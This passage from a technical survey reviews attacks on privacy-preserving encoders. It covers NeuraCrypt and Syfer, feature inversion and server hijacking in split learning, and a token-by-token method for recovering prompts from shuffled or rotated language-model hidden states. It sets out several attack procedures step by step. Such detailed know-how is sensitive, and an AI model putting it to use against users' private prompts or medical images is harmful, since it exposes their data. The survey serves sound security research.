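The creators mainly objected to the assumption about what the attacker knew. A hospital would publish only encodings, so an attacker could collect X-rays from other sources but wouldn't have the hospital's own. The creators had set a second challenge for this situation, which they called the main challenge. In it, the attacker must recover the secret encoder from the encodings and a separate collection of similar images. It was unsolved in 2021. They regarded the challenge with matching datasets as a simplified step toward it, and argued that an attacker who obtained a few originals would still face a problem closer to the second challenge.

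They also rejected the description of the second challenge as a ciphertext-only setting, because the attacker knows what X-rays look like and how the hospital generates its network. That knowledge had been enough to break linear encoders, so the challenge was not trivially safe.

This objection is serious because the attack used every original in the dataset and does not show that an outsider with only public X-rays could identify a patient. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that "we can not perform a 'ciphertext-only' attack" and that NeuraCrypt is safe for now if the hospital releases only encodings.

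Their reply was mainly about which security standard to apply. They argued that the first challenge would be impossible to solve if the scheme met the ideal definition in the NeuraCrypt paper, which assumes an attacker who knows every possible image. They also argued that nobody would excuse a cipher that failed against known messages, even if its key had not yet been recovered from ciphertexts alone.

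They also argued that passing the second challenge would mean little. An encoder could publish the original image followed by a long string of digits that a secret random function computes from the image. The challenge scores attackers on how well they predict the encodings of new images. Nobody could predict the digits, so this encoder would pass even though it hides nothing. The creators objected that the challenge also allows an attacker to win by identifying the originals. Carlini and colleagues accepted that a better scoring rule could fix the problem, but still considered the setting too easy on the encoder.

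The creators' scenario is the more realistic for a hospital deciding whether to publish. But the only evidence of safety in that scenario is that known attacks have failed, and part of the successful attack works there too. Step 3, which puts the shuffled patches of all scans into a common order, uses only encodings. An attacker can also learn something about the contrast of each patch from the moments, whatever the key. Combining the two might produce a rough contrast map of each scan, although Carlini and colleagues did not pursue attacks of this kind.

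### PEOPL and the problem of overlap

Many of the same researchers returned to the idea two years later. Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023), in *PEOPL*, keep NeuraCrypt's image encoder but measure privacy by entropy, which is the attacker's average uncertainty in bits. If four keys remain equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. They show that

$$H(\text{key} \mid \text{encodings}) = H(\text{data} \mid \text{encodings}) + H(\text{key} \mid \text{data, encodings}),$$

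where the attacker's background knowledge is taken as given throughout. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the key when the attacker also has the originals. To show that it is close to zero for their encoder, the authors attacked it themselves. Given the originals and encodings in scrambled order, their network found the right match 89.4% of the time, and they could then fit a close copy of the encoder. So they confirm the weakness that Carlini and colleagues had found. For an attacker without the originals, they conclude, hiding the key and hiding the data amount to the same thing.

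This makes any overlap between the private dataset and the attacker's own images dangerous. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues advise owners to remove public images before encoding the rest. A hospital could remove images that appear in published collections, but it can't know which patients have copies of their scans or have shared them.

The PEOPL paper also argues that the 2020 impossibility theorems don't apply to its scheme. One reason it gives is that PEOPL isn't linear and doesn't mix images. This is irrelevant because the theorems cover encoders of any form. The better reason is that PEOPL uses a secret key.

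PEOPL extends the method to text with a random recurrent network, which reads a message word by word and updates a list of numbers as it goes. The starting values are the key. Encoding reduced accuracy more for text than for X-rays. The AUC for detecting spam fell from about 99% to 89%, and combining two owners' encodings under separate keys gave 87%, slightly less than either owner's encodings alone. The paper advises against using PEOPL for sensitive data "today".

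### Training the encoder to resist matching

In *Syfer*, Yala and colleagues accept that random layers alone give too little privacy. Their encoder alternates random layers, which are the secret key, with trained layers, which can be public. During training, an attacker network tries to match scans with their encodings, and the trained layers are updated to make it fail. They are also updated to help a decoder network reconstruct the scans from encodings made with one fixed key, so that the encodings stay informative.

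The attacker network can fail while the decoder succeeds because the attacker network has to handle a new key every time, whereas the decoder only has to learn one. A researcher who trains a classifier on the hospital's encodings also has only one key to learn, as does an attacker who obtains enough matched pairs. Syfer's threat model excludes such attackers.

Syfer also encodes the labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a secret coin toss determines whether a published 1 means diseased or healthy. The hospital reverses this encoding when it uses the trained classifier.

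Yala and colleagues trained Syfer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, using images of 64×64 pixels. Classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.78 on Syfer's encodings and 0.86 on the original images. With untrained layers in the same design, the average was 0.84. DP-Image, which relies on added noise, scored 0.53 at its most private setting. The loss from using Syfer is greater than it appears from these scores, because a classifier trained on original scans matched Syfer's accuracy with only 1/32 of the data.

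### What guesswork measures

Syfer's measure of privacy is guesswork. The attacker has 10,000 original scans and their encodings, and ranks all 100 million possible pairs from most to least likely. Guesswork is the position of the first correct pair in this list. For $n$ scans ranked at random, the expected value is

$$\frac{n^2+1}{n+1},$$

which is about 10,000 here. An encoder that lets the attacker confidently identify even one patient has a guesswork of 1. This makes guesswork stricter than an average over all patients, which could look good while a few patients were completely exposed.

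| Encoder | Attacker network | Average guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| InstaHide | Same type as in Syfer's training | 1 |
| DAUnTLeSS | Same type as in Syfer's training | 1 |
| Syfer with untrained layers | Same type as in Syfer's training | 1.7 |
| Syfer | Same type as in Syfer's training | 8,476 |
| Syfer | Vision transformer | 8,411 |
| Syfer | ResNet-18 (a standard image network) | 10,070 |

The paper's headline figure is 8,411 guesses, close to the 10,000 expected from random guessing. But an attacker with no information can do better by picking one scan and trying it against every encoding in turn. According to the paper, this takes about 5,000 guesses on average.

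A leak can also leave the average guesswork unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, there are two scans and two possible keys, and the hospital chooses the first key with probability 2/3. An attacker who guesses that key has a guesswork of 1 if right and 3 if wrong. The average is 5/3, the same as if both keys were equally likely.

A more basic problem is that the definition assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the exact probability of every pair, but the experiments use a trained network instead. If the network finds matches quickly, the encoder is certainly leaking, but if it doesn't, either the encoder is private or the network may have missed something. The result is an estimate of privacy, not a lower bound on it. NeuraCrypt had also withstood its creators' tests. Yala and colleagues acknowledge that more powerful models may attack Syfer more successfully.

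Their own results suggest such an attack. The table covers scans published without labels, which nobody could use to train a diagnostic classifier. For scans published with encoded labels, the average guesswork ranged from 1,697 to 13,189, depending on the diagnosis. With unencoded labels, it fell to between 36 and 80. But the label key is a single random bit that decides whether 1 means diseased or healthy. An attacker can rank the pairs once for each meaning and take guesses alternately from the two lists. One of the meanings must be right, so this should take only about twice as many guesses as with unencoded labels, or roughly 70 to 160.

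## What can a server recover in split inference and split learning?

NeuraCrypt and Syfer depend on a secret network that attackers can't run. Split inference, in which a device runs a network's first layers and a server runs the rest, normally has no such secret. The server often knows exactly how the device computed the encoding, because many applications use a network that anyone can download. Researchers in this area usually call the encoding "features".

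The original aim of splitting networks was efficiency. *DRAG* recounts that Kang and colleagues proposed it in 2017 to speed up predictions and save power. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) explains that a small device may lack the processing power, memory and battery for a large network, while sending every raw input to a server uses a lot of bandwidth. Running a few layers on the device can reduce the amount of data to send. Splitting also seemed to protect privacy, since the server no longer received the raw input. But the server needs the decrypted features to do its work, and *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) notes that encryption in transit doesn't prevent reconstruction once the features are exposed.

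Suppose a patient is 50 years old and weighs 80 kilograms, and the device's only layer computes the sum of these numbers, 130, and their difference, 30. If the device sends both results, a server that knows what the layer computes can solve the two equations for the patient's age and weight. If the device sent only the sum, a 60-year-old weighing 70 kilograms or a 10-year-old weighing 120 would fit equally well, so the server would have to pick the most plausible patient. Attacks on images work in much the same way with thousands of numbers.

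### Three ways to invert the features

He and colleagues devised an attack for each of three levels of knowledge. If the server knows the client's layers $f_c$, it can search for an image whose features match the features $h$ that it received:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \|f_c(x) - h\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth images over noisy ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker relies on this prior. The search starts from a plain grey image and adjusts it in 500 steps for an early split or 5,000 for a late one.

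If the server can't see the client's layers but can submit inputs to them, it can collect pairs of images and their features, then train an inverse network to turn features back into images. Training takes time, but the trained network reconstructs each new image in a single pass.

A server that can do neither still has its own half of the network, $f_s$. It trains a substitute $g$ for the client's layers on labelled images like the client's, so that $f_s(g(x))$ gives the correct labels. Because $f_s$ was trained on the features that $f_c$ produces, $g$ has to produce similar ones. The server then runs the search on $g$ instead of $f_c$.

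He and colleagues tested these attacks on a network with six convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, and two fully connected ones. The table gives the structural similarity between recovered and original CIFAR-10 images. They considered recovered images scoring below 0.3 unrecognisable.

| What the server has | Split after layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
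| The client's layers | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries and similar images | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries with random noise only | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| No queries, but similar images and the design of the client's layers | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| No queries, only similar images | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

The near-perfect recovery after one layer isn't surprising, because that layer's 64 filters turn the 3,072 numbers in a picture into roughly 20 times as many, so hardly any information is lost. Sending this output instead of the picture doesn't save bandwidth either. Later layers discard more information, so the attacker has to rely more on knowing what the pictures look like.

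In a smaller network for handwritten digits, recovery without queries became much worse at the first fully connected layer, which mixes values from the whole image and usually has fewer outputs than inputs. He and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least one such layer on the device. But these layers normally come last, so the device would also have to run all the convolutional layers, leaving little computation for the server.

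### Diffusion models as priors

The poor results after the sixth layer are partly due to a weak prior. Total variation captures little more than that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Image generators capture far more of what photographs look like, and later attacks use them to fill in details that the features don't determine. GLASS, from 2023, searches among the images that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce, and *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* also uses a GAN.

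*DRAG* uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. The diffusion model predicts the finished image from the current noisy version.
2. The attacker runs this prediction through the client's layers and compares the features with those from the victim.
3. The attacker works out which change to the image would reduce the difference, and steers the next denoising step in that direction.

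The attacker repeats each step several times, because a single correction isn't enough for a complicated network. The main targets were CLIP and DINOv2, two public vision transformers that developers often use unchanged, so it is realistic to assume that the server knows the client's layers. The table shows the results for CLIP, which has 12 layers, measured by a version of structural similarity that compares images at several scales.

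| Attack | Prior | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by He and colleagues | Smoothness | 0.861 | 0.689 | 0.496 | 0.388 |
| GLASS | GAN | 0.909 | 0.711 | 0.385 | 0.240 |
| DRAG | Stable Diffusion | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.797 | 0.674 |
| DRAG | Diffusion model trained on bedrooms | 0.949 | 0.824 | 0.538 | 0.396 |

So even a client that runs all 12 layers may not be safe. One likely reason is that this kind of transformer doesn't shrink the data from layer to layer. It cuts a 224×224 picture into 196 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers at every layer, as many as the patch has colour values. The advice to split later came from networks that shrink the data as they go.

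The last row shows how much the attack depends on its prior. With a model trained only on images of bedrooms, DRAG did about as well as before at layer 3, where the features determine most of the image, but hardly better than the 2019 search at layer 12. Some of the detail in the good reconstructions must therefore come from Stable Diffusion. An inverse network alone scored 0.744 at layer 12, higher than DRAG, but its images were less convincing. By a measure that compares what images appear to show, DRAG's were much closer to the originals (0.933 against 0.666). The experiments used only 30 images, ten from each of three collections.

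*Conditioning Source and Velocity* acknowledges that features don't fully determine an image, so restoring it requires generating plausible details. The privacy loss depends on which details are generated. An invented curtain pattern reveals nothing about the victim's home, but the furniture and the people in the room may still be correct.

Attackers can use a generator without access to the client's layers. Without the client's design or weights, *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) translates the features into the compressed code of a pre-trained image decoder, refines the code and decodes it. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that gradually moves a random starting point towards an image. The client's features determine both where the process starts and how it proceeds. This attack outperforms earlier methods, usually by more when the features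 are compressed or defended.

Sending less data doesn't necessarily protect the input either. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examines clients that send only the largest feature values, or only their positions. An inverse network trained on as few as 100 images outperformed an attack that knew the client's layers but had no example images. It also worked on kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

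### How a server can hijack training

In each round of split learning, the client sends the server features for a batch of private examples. The server runs its layers on these features, computes the loss (a measure of prediction error), and updates its weights. It then returns a gradient, which the client uses to update its layers. Multiple clients take turns, each passing the updated client layers to the next.

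The server has no access to the client's layers and can't query them, which was supposed to make inversion difficult. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, found a way around this. The client changes its layers in whatever direction the gradient indicates, and has no way of checking that the gradient comes from the agreed task. A malicious server can therefore train the client's layers to produce features that it already knows how to invert. The attack, called feature-space hijacking, needs a collection of unlabelled images similar to the client's:

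1. The server trains a pilot network to turn these images into features and a decoder to turn the features back into images.
2. It trains a third network, the discriminator, to tell the pilot's features from the client's.
3. It sends the client a gradient that makes the client's features look more like the pilot's to the discriminator.
4. Once the two kinds of features look alike, it runs the client's features through the decoder.

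If $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that features came from the pilot, the client unknowingly minimises $\log(1 - D(f_c(x)))$ instead of the error on the agreed task. The server doesn't have the private images, so it can't compare the client's and pilot's features for the same image and can only make the two sets of features similar overall. In principle, the decoder could therefore reconstruct one person's face as someone else's, but in the experiments the reconstructions were accurate for digits, clothing, handwritten characters and celebrity faces.

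Splitting later only slowed the attack. It took about 1,000 rounds for digits and 3,000 for faces, and the server can prolong training if it needs more rounds, because clients rely on it to report the model's performance. The server's images didn't have to match the client's closely. Pasquini and colleagues attacked a varied collection of faces with a server that had only pictures of celebrities, and recovered images of babies and black-and-white photographs, neither of which the celebrity collection contained. An attacker who wants only one attribute can replace the decoder with a classifier. One such classifier identified people's sex with more than 90% accuracy.

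Pasquini and colleagues thought clients would struggle to detect the hijacking attack because they never hold the whole network and so can't test it. A server could even train a dummy network to show them a falling loss. *LightSplit* (2026) cites later work that detects the manipulation, and therefore treats passive attacks, in which the server follows the protocol, as the main practical threat. One passive attack, SDAR, matches the quality of hijacking. Much like the 2019 query-free attack, it trains a substitute for the client's layers to work with the server's own. The substitute is more faithful because the server's layers have learned alongside the client's and retain information about the private data.

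A client can also attack other clients, even if the server is honest. In an experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, one malicious client among eleven trained an image generator, using the shared network to evaluate its output. The generator learned to produce typical images of a class that only other clients had, such as one person's face.

### Labels in the gradients

In the basic form of split learning, the client sends its labels to the server. To keep them private, the client can instead take the server's final output, compute the loss itself and send back a gradient. If the client adds no layers of its own after that output, the gradient reveals the label. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three diagnoses, and the second is correct. With the usual loss, the gradient for the three outputs is the probabilities minus the correct answer (0, 1, 0). The result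 is 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, in which the only negative number is the one for the correct diagnosis.

Extra layers on the client hide this pattern but may not hide the label. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats label reconstruction from gradients as a separate category of attack. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a general method that starts from a made-up input and label and adjusts both until they produce the observed gradient. Keeping the labels on the client doesn't prevent hijacking either. The server can feed made-up values to the client's final layers, ignore the gradient they return, and send its own gradient to the client's first layers.

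### What the heuristic defences optimise

Most defences train the client's layers to keep the information needed for the task and discard the rest. They differ mainly in how they measure the information to be discarded.

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, use distance correlation. For a batch of inputs $X$ and their features $Z$, this measure compares the distances between inputs with the distances between their features. It is high if similar pictures have similar features, and zero if inputs and features are statistically independent. The client's layers learn to minimise

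$$\alpha_1\,\mathrm{DCOR}(X, Z) + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{CCE}(Y_{\text{true}}, Y),$$

where the second term is the ordinary classification loss. In one experiment, distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22 with a much smaller drop in accuracy. A decoder trained on matched pairs of images and features then produced faces close to the average face.

However, a low distance correlation doesn't make features hard to invert. Suppose a lookup table randomly shuffles the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Nearby numbers are scattered, so the distance correlation between the original and shuffled numbers is close to zero, but anyone with the table can reverse the shuffle perfectly. Pasquini and colleagues describe how a malicious server could steer the client towards features that also have a low distance correlation but are easy to invert. Even without this trick, NoPeek failed to stop hijacking at practical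 settings. Very large values of $\alpha_1$ interfered with the attack, but they also prevented the network from learning anything useful, and the server could overcome them by multiplying its own loss by 25. NoPeek's threat model had explicitly excluded malicious training.

*Shredder* (2019) adds noise to the features and learns which noise distribution reduces accuracy least. It aims to reduce mutual information, the average amount that the noisy features reveal about the input. Because this is hard to calculate during training, Shredder uses the signal-to-noise ratio instead. If the owner names an attribute to protect, training can also penalise noise that leaves the attribute predictable.

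Both measures can look good while private data leaks. Heavy noise on half of the features lowers the overall signal-to-noise ratio, but the other half may still reveal the whole image. Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if a few patients' scans leak completely. Maeng and colleagues object that nobody has connected distance correlation or mutual information, as these defences use them, to a concrete definition of privacy. They instead control the noise through Fisher information, which limits reconstruction error under certain assumptions.

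Adversarial training measures reconstruction more directly. As in Syfer, the encoder trains against a simulated attacker, but this one is a decoder, $\mathrm{Dec}$, that tries to recover the input:

$$\min_{f_c,\,f_s}\left(L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\mathrm{Dec}} G\right)$$

Here $G$ measures how well the decoder does, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the owner will give up to stop it. In practice, the decoder is a single network with one architecture, and the client's layers may learn to produce features that it can't decode but another network can. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence of privacy than the failure of the best possible decoder would be.

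The real attacker also has more time. The client's layers stop changing once the owner deploys them, so an attacker can train against them for as long as necessary and use methods developed after the owner's test. So this test, like Syfer's, only estimates privacy.

### A later attack on the defended features

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, showed that a better attacker can recover much more from defended features. Their attack uses traces of the image's spatial structure that remain in adversarially trained features. The attacker first trains an undefended copy of the target network on similar images, then runs the same images through the copy and the defended layers to get pairs of clean and disguised features. One network learns from these pairs to turn disguised features into clean ones, and a second learns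 to turn the restored features into an image.

The table shows the structural similarity for celebrity faces when the split comes after the second block of layers. The older attack, an inverse network like the one He and colleagues used, scored 0.785 when no defence was used.

| Defence | Older attack | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Random noise | 0.289 | 0.500 |
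| Randomly deleting features | 0.416 | 0.591 |

By the older test, adversarial training removed more than half of the similarity, but the new attack recovered most of what was lost. The attack requires queries to the defended layers and many similar images (about 81,000 in this experiment). The attacker's copy doesn't need the same design as the target, and in tests on CIFAR-10, copies with two other designs worked about as well.

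At the latest splits, the new attack performed about the same as the older one. After the first fully connected layer, its score against adversarial training was 0.397, compared with 0.399 for the older attack. Stronger defense settings also limited the attack, but they made the classifier less accurate. For an early split on CIFAR-10, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 reduced the new attack's similarity from 0.950 to 0.490 and the classifier's accuracy from 83.1% to 76.5%.

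*DRAG* later overcame two more defences of CLIP at its last layer. Against the strongest NoPeek setting tested, DRAG achieved a similarity of 0.447, compared with 0.227 for the best older attack. DRAG at first failed against DISCO, a defence that removes some groups of features, with a similarity of 0.079. But the removed groups have unusually small values, so the attacker can find them and leave them out of the comparison, which raised the similarity to 0.456.

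Shuffling the patches, as NeuraCrypt does, worked better. A small network still predicted a patch's original position correctly 21% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 196 positions. Even with these predictions, DRAG produced worse images than before, though some still showed the main features of the originals. The evidence for shuffling and late splits as defences is again only that particular attacks did badly, which Hwang and colleagues consider an unsound basis for trusting an encoder.

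## Can obfuscated prompts and hidden states protect users of language models?

An attacker can often recover text exactly, whereas reconstructing a photograph from its features usually means inventing some of the details. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 128,000. An embedding table gives each token a vector, and each layer of the model turns these vectors into new vectors called hidden states. Each guess at a token is either right or wrong, and the attacker has only about 128,000 to try. Many services also run models whose weights anyone can download, so the server can compute the hidden states for any guess.

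Sending embeddings instead of words hides very little, because the server can look up the nearest entry in the public embedding table. Fine-tuning the model privately changes the table, but *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) found that the correct token was still among the server's ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. Hidden states from later layers look less like the table's entries. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies systems in which several computers each run some of the layers. Two of its three attacks reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy, and early layers were the most vulnerable.

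### What the shuffling schemes reveal

Secure multiparty computation can keep hidden states secret, but it is slow at nonlinear steps such as softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. Three schemes save time by revealing the hidden states in shuffled form. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, the hidden states at one layer form a table with $N$ rows and $d$ columns.

- STIP involves a developer who owns the model, a server that runs it, and a user. The developer and the user share a secret column order. The server gets the model's weights, rearranged to match, and the user's embeddings with their columns shuffled. It sees the hidden states of every layer in this form.
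- Centaur has the same three roles. The developer and the server carry out most of the attention calculation on secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that reveal a value only when combined. At the nonlinear steps, the developer sees column-shuffled hidden states.
- PermLLM splits the calculation between the user and the model's host, also with secret shares. At softmax and normalisation, one party sees a table in which the numbers in each row have been shuffled separately, and then the rows as well.

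All three papers argue that nobody could try every possible order. For 50 tokens and 4,096 columns, PermLLM's double shuffle has $50! \cdot (4096!)^{50}$ orders, a number with about 651,000 digits.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, first attacked hidden states that nobody had shuffled. In most current chatbots, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker who knows the weights can work from left to right:

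1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model as a one-token prompt. The token whose hidden state matches the first row is the first token of the prompt.
2. Run every two-token prompt that starts with this token, and compare the results with the second row.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt one token at a time takes at most 6.4 million comparisons, whereas trying every possible prompt would take $128{,}000^{50}$, or about $10^{255}$.

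Matches are rarely exact because different processors round numbers differently, so the attacker adds up the absolute differences between two rows and accepts a token if the total is below a threshold. The attacker saves time by first trying the tokens that a language model predicts are most likely. The attack then needs only about 100 guesses per token and takes about two minutes for a 50-token prompt.

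Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 web texts and six layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered every prompt perfectly from Gemma's hidden states and at least 99.7% of prompts from Llama's. Splitting the model at a later layer makes images harder to recover, but it gave these prompts almost no protection.

The attack needs different prompts to have different hidden states. *Cascade* (Thomas et al.) states that two prompts never share hidden states, although its evidence is that collisions were rare in practice. The claim is plausible, since a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, and 17 bits are enough to identify one of 128,000 tokens. The attack also only needs hidden states to differ between the 128,000 possible next tokens after the part of the prompt it has already recovered, not between all possible prompts.

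Prompts are easy to recover from hidden states because the attacker can confirm each token before moving to the next, much as Chang and Case decoded scrambled images one pixel at a time. Recovery wouldn't be easy just because different prompts produce different hidden states. A cipher also has to turn different messages into different ciphertexts, or the recipient couldn't decrypt them.

### Why shuffling doesn't stop the attack

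If the columns are shuffled, the attacker sorts the numbers in both rows before comparing them. A row (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and its shuffled version (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). Sorting also defeated the four-pixel shuffle, and it works here because two different tokens almost never give the same collection of numbers.

If the rows are shuffled, the attacker compares each candidate with every row that is still unmatched. Exactly one row depends on only the first token, one other depends on only the first two, and so on. Shuffling increases the number of comparisons to at most 163 million for 50 tokens, but the attacker still runs the model no more than 6.4 million times.

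Thomas and colleagues attacked PermLLM's double shuffle and perfectly recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts from Gemma, depending on the layer, and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama.

In STIP and Centaur, the server doesn't have the embedding table it needs to test its guesses. But many models reuse that table in their output layer, and the server has a shuffled copy of that layer. With other models, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it receives. STIP is even easier to attack when the model's weights are public. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, point out that the server can then work out the secret order by comparing the shuffled weights with the originals.

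They disagree with Thomas and colleagues about PermLLM, which they consider secure for public models. According to their description, the user is the party that sees the shuffled hidden states. If so, the attack would only let users recover their own prompts, and the shuffle would mainly protect the host's weights. Thomas and colleagues treat the scheme as insecure because any party that receives these hidden states can decode them. But they haven't broken the freer shuffle that PermLLM uses for some other steps, in which any number can move to any place in the table.

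STIP and Centaur also rely on a theorem about distance correlation, the measure that NoPeek is designed to reduce. A low distance correlation doesn't prevent reconstruction. Under the theorem, a randomly transformed and shuffled vector has, on average, no higher distance correlation with the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's entries does. The designers assume that nobody could recover a vector from one such sum. But an attacker only has to tell 128,000 tokens apart, and one number with enough digits might make that possible, although Thomas and colleagues didn't test this.

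They also tried several changes to Gemma that might disrupt the matching. The table gives the similarity between recovered and original text at the most vulnerable layer (1 means identical) and the model's score on a general benchmark.

| Change | Not shuffled | Rows and columns shuffled | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 on the embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
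| Noise of 0.1 on the embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| A random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

A little noise combined with shuffling stopped this attack without harming the model. Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might still succeed. In the conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), they propose a different defence called Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several parties.

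Revealing only a small part of the model's state may not be safe either. Some language models summarise the conversation in a recurrent state of fixed size. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) gave an attacker a random 0.149% of the numbers in such a state. The attacker identified a private condition from the conversation 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to about 40%.

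### Rotating the hidden states

In ConjFormer, Yukhimchuk and colleagues rotate the embeddings instead of shuffling them. The client multiplies each embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix $U$, which preserves lengths and the angles between vectors. The client also uploads transformed weights, in which a layer's matrix $W$ becomes $OWU^{\top}$, where $O$ is another secret orthogonal matrix. A rotated input then gives the correct output in rotated form. The client reverses the final rotation and chooses the next token itself. This requires a slightly simpler normalisation step than usual.

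Accuracy changes little. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) was between 1.0% lower and 0.4% higher than for ordinary models. The transformed matrices are the same size as the originals, so the server's workload stays about the same. But the client has to fine-tune the model on its own hardware and keep the new embedding table secret.

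This fine-tuning is essential for privacy. Rotation doesn't change the length of an embedding, and nearly every token has an embedding of a different length, so the server could use the public table to identify almost all tokens by length alone. It could also look for the rotation that best maps the public weights onto the uploaded ones. Fine-tuning makes both attacks harder by moving the weights away from the public versions, so a client that fine-tunes less would have less protection. Yukhimchuk and colleagues chose a high learning rate to move the weights far enough, and the server's ten best guesses then included the correct token at most 1.3% of the time.

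Yukhimchuk and colleagues state that ConjFormer is "not a cryptographic or differentially private mechanism". The attack results come from their own tests, and they acknowledge that known prompts or a reused key may allow stronger attacks. The server can still see attention scores, the angles between embeddings, and which tokens repeat. In models like Llama, which don't add position information to the embeddings, a token has the same rotated embedding wherever it appears, so the server sees a substitution cipher with tokens in place of letters. An attacker who knows enough of the prompts can also calculate the key, as with the image encoder that multiplied every patch by one secret matrix. For the Llama model in the experiments, 2,048 independent embeddings would be enough. The private table makes this calculation less exact, since the attacker knows the embeddings only approximately.

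### A secret vocabulary

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) proposes AloePri, a method from ByteDance researchers that disguises the prompt with a substitution cipher. The client chooses a secret permutation of the vocabulary and replaces every token accordingly. The server receives meaningless text and returns a meaningless answer, which the client translates back. "Covariant" means that the client transforms the model along with the data, so that the effects largely cancel. The client rearranges the embedding table and the output layer to fit the secret vocabulary, adds noise to both, and multiplies the weights of all layers by secret matrices to hide the rearrangement.

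The server can run the result with ordinary software at almost normal speed. With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, the time per token rose from 19.1 to 19.6 milliseconds, and accuracy fell by at most 3.5%. Preparing this model took eight hours, but the client only has to do this once per secret vocabulary.

The same paper tests a competing method, the Stained Glass Transform, which runs a network on the client to add learned noise to the embeddings. Like Shredder, it is designed to reduce mutual information while keeping the model's answers useful. The table compares the two competing methods on Qwen2.5-14B.

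| | Unprotected | AloePri | Stained Glass Transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 82.0% | 80.6% | 30.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.1% | 79.5% | 34.7% |
| Tokens recovered by a trained inverse network | not applicable | 0% | 98.6% |
| Tokens recovered by the best attack tested | not applicable | 13.5% | 98.6% |

The Stained Glass Transform did badly on both accuracy and privacy, but Lin and colleagues had to write their own version because its creators had not released their code. With it, the model scored 30% on an exam where guessing gives 25%, so this version may not have worked as intended. The result still shows that noise can ruin a model's answers while leaving nearly every token recoverable.

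AloePri comes with a theorem, based on a variant of differential privacy, that limits how much the server can learn. The limit is a parameter $\epsilon$, and small values mean strong privacy. Unless the client also adds noise to the prompt, the theorem gives $\epsilon = (n-1)\epsilon_2$, where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary and

$$\epsilon_2 \ge \pi^2 \cdot \frac{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2}{2\sigma_e^2}.$$

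Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest singular values of the embedding table, and $\sigma_e$ is the size of the noise. By default, the noise is as large as the standard deviation of the table's entries. The squares of the table's $d$ singular values then add up to at least $nd\sigma_e^2$, so the squares of the two largest add up to at least $2n\sigma_e^2$. This makes $\epsilon_2$ at least $\pi^2 n$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\epsilon$ is then at least about $10^{11}$, which gives no protection. If the client does add noise to the prompt, with an $\epsilon$ of 10, AloePri improves that $\epsilon$ by less than a billionth under the theorem.

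AloePri's privacy therefore depends on how well it resists actual attacks. Lin and colleagues say that they aim for security against limited attackers, not the worst case. The most successful of their seven attacks sorts and matches the public and transformed weights to find the secret vocabulary. It recovered 4.8% of tokens with DeepSeek, 13.5% with Qwen2.5-14B and 25% with Qwen3-14B, but less than 3% of personal details such as names and addresses. When they halved the noise on the embedding table, it recovered over 30% of tokens. Another attack compares how often tokens occur in the client's text and in similar public text. Even when the public text came from the same collection as the client's, the correct token was among the attack's 100 best guesses only 16.5% of the time.

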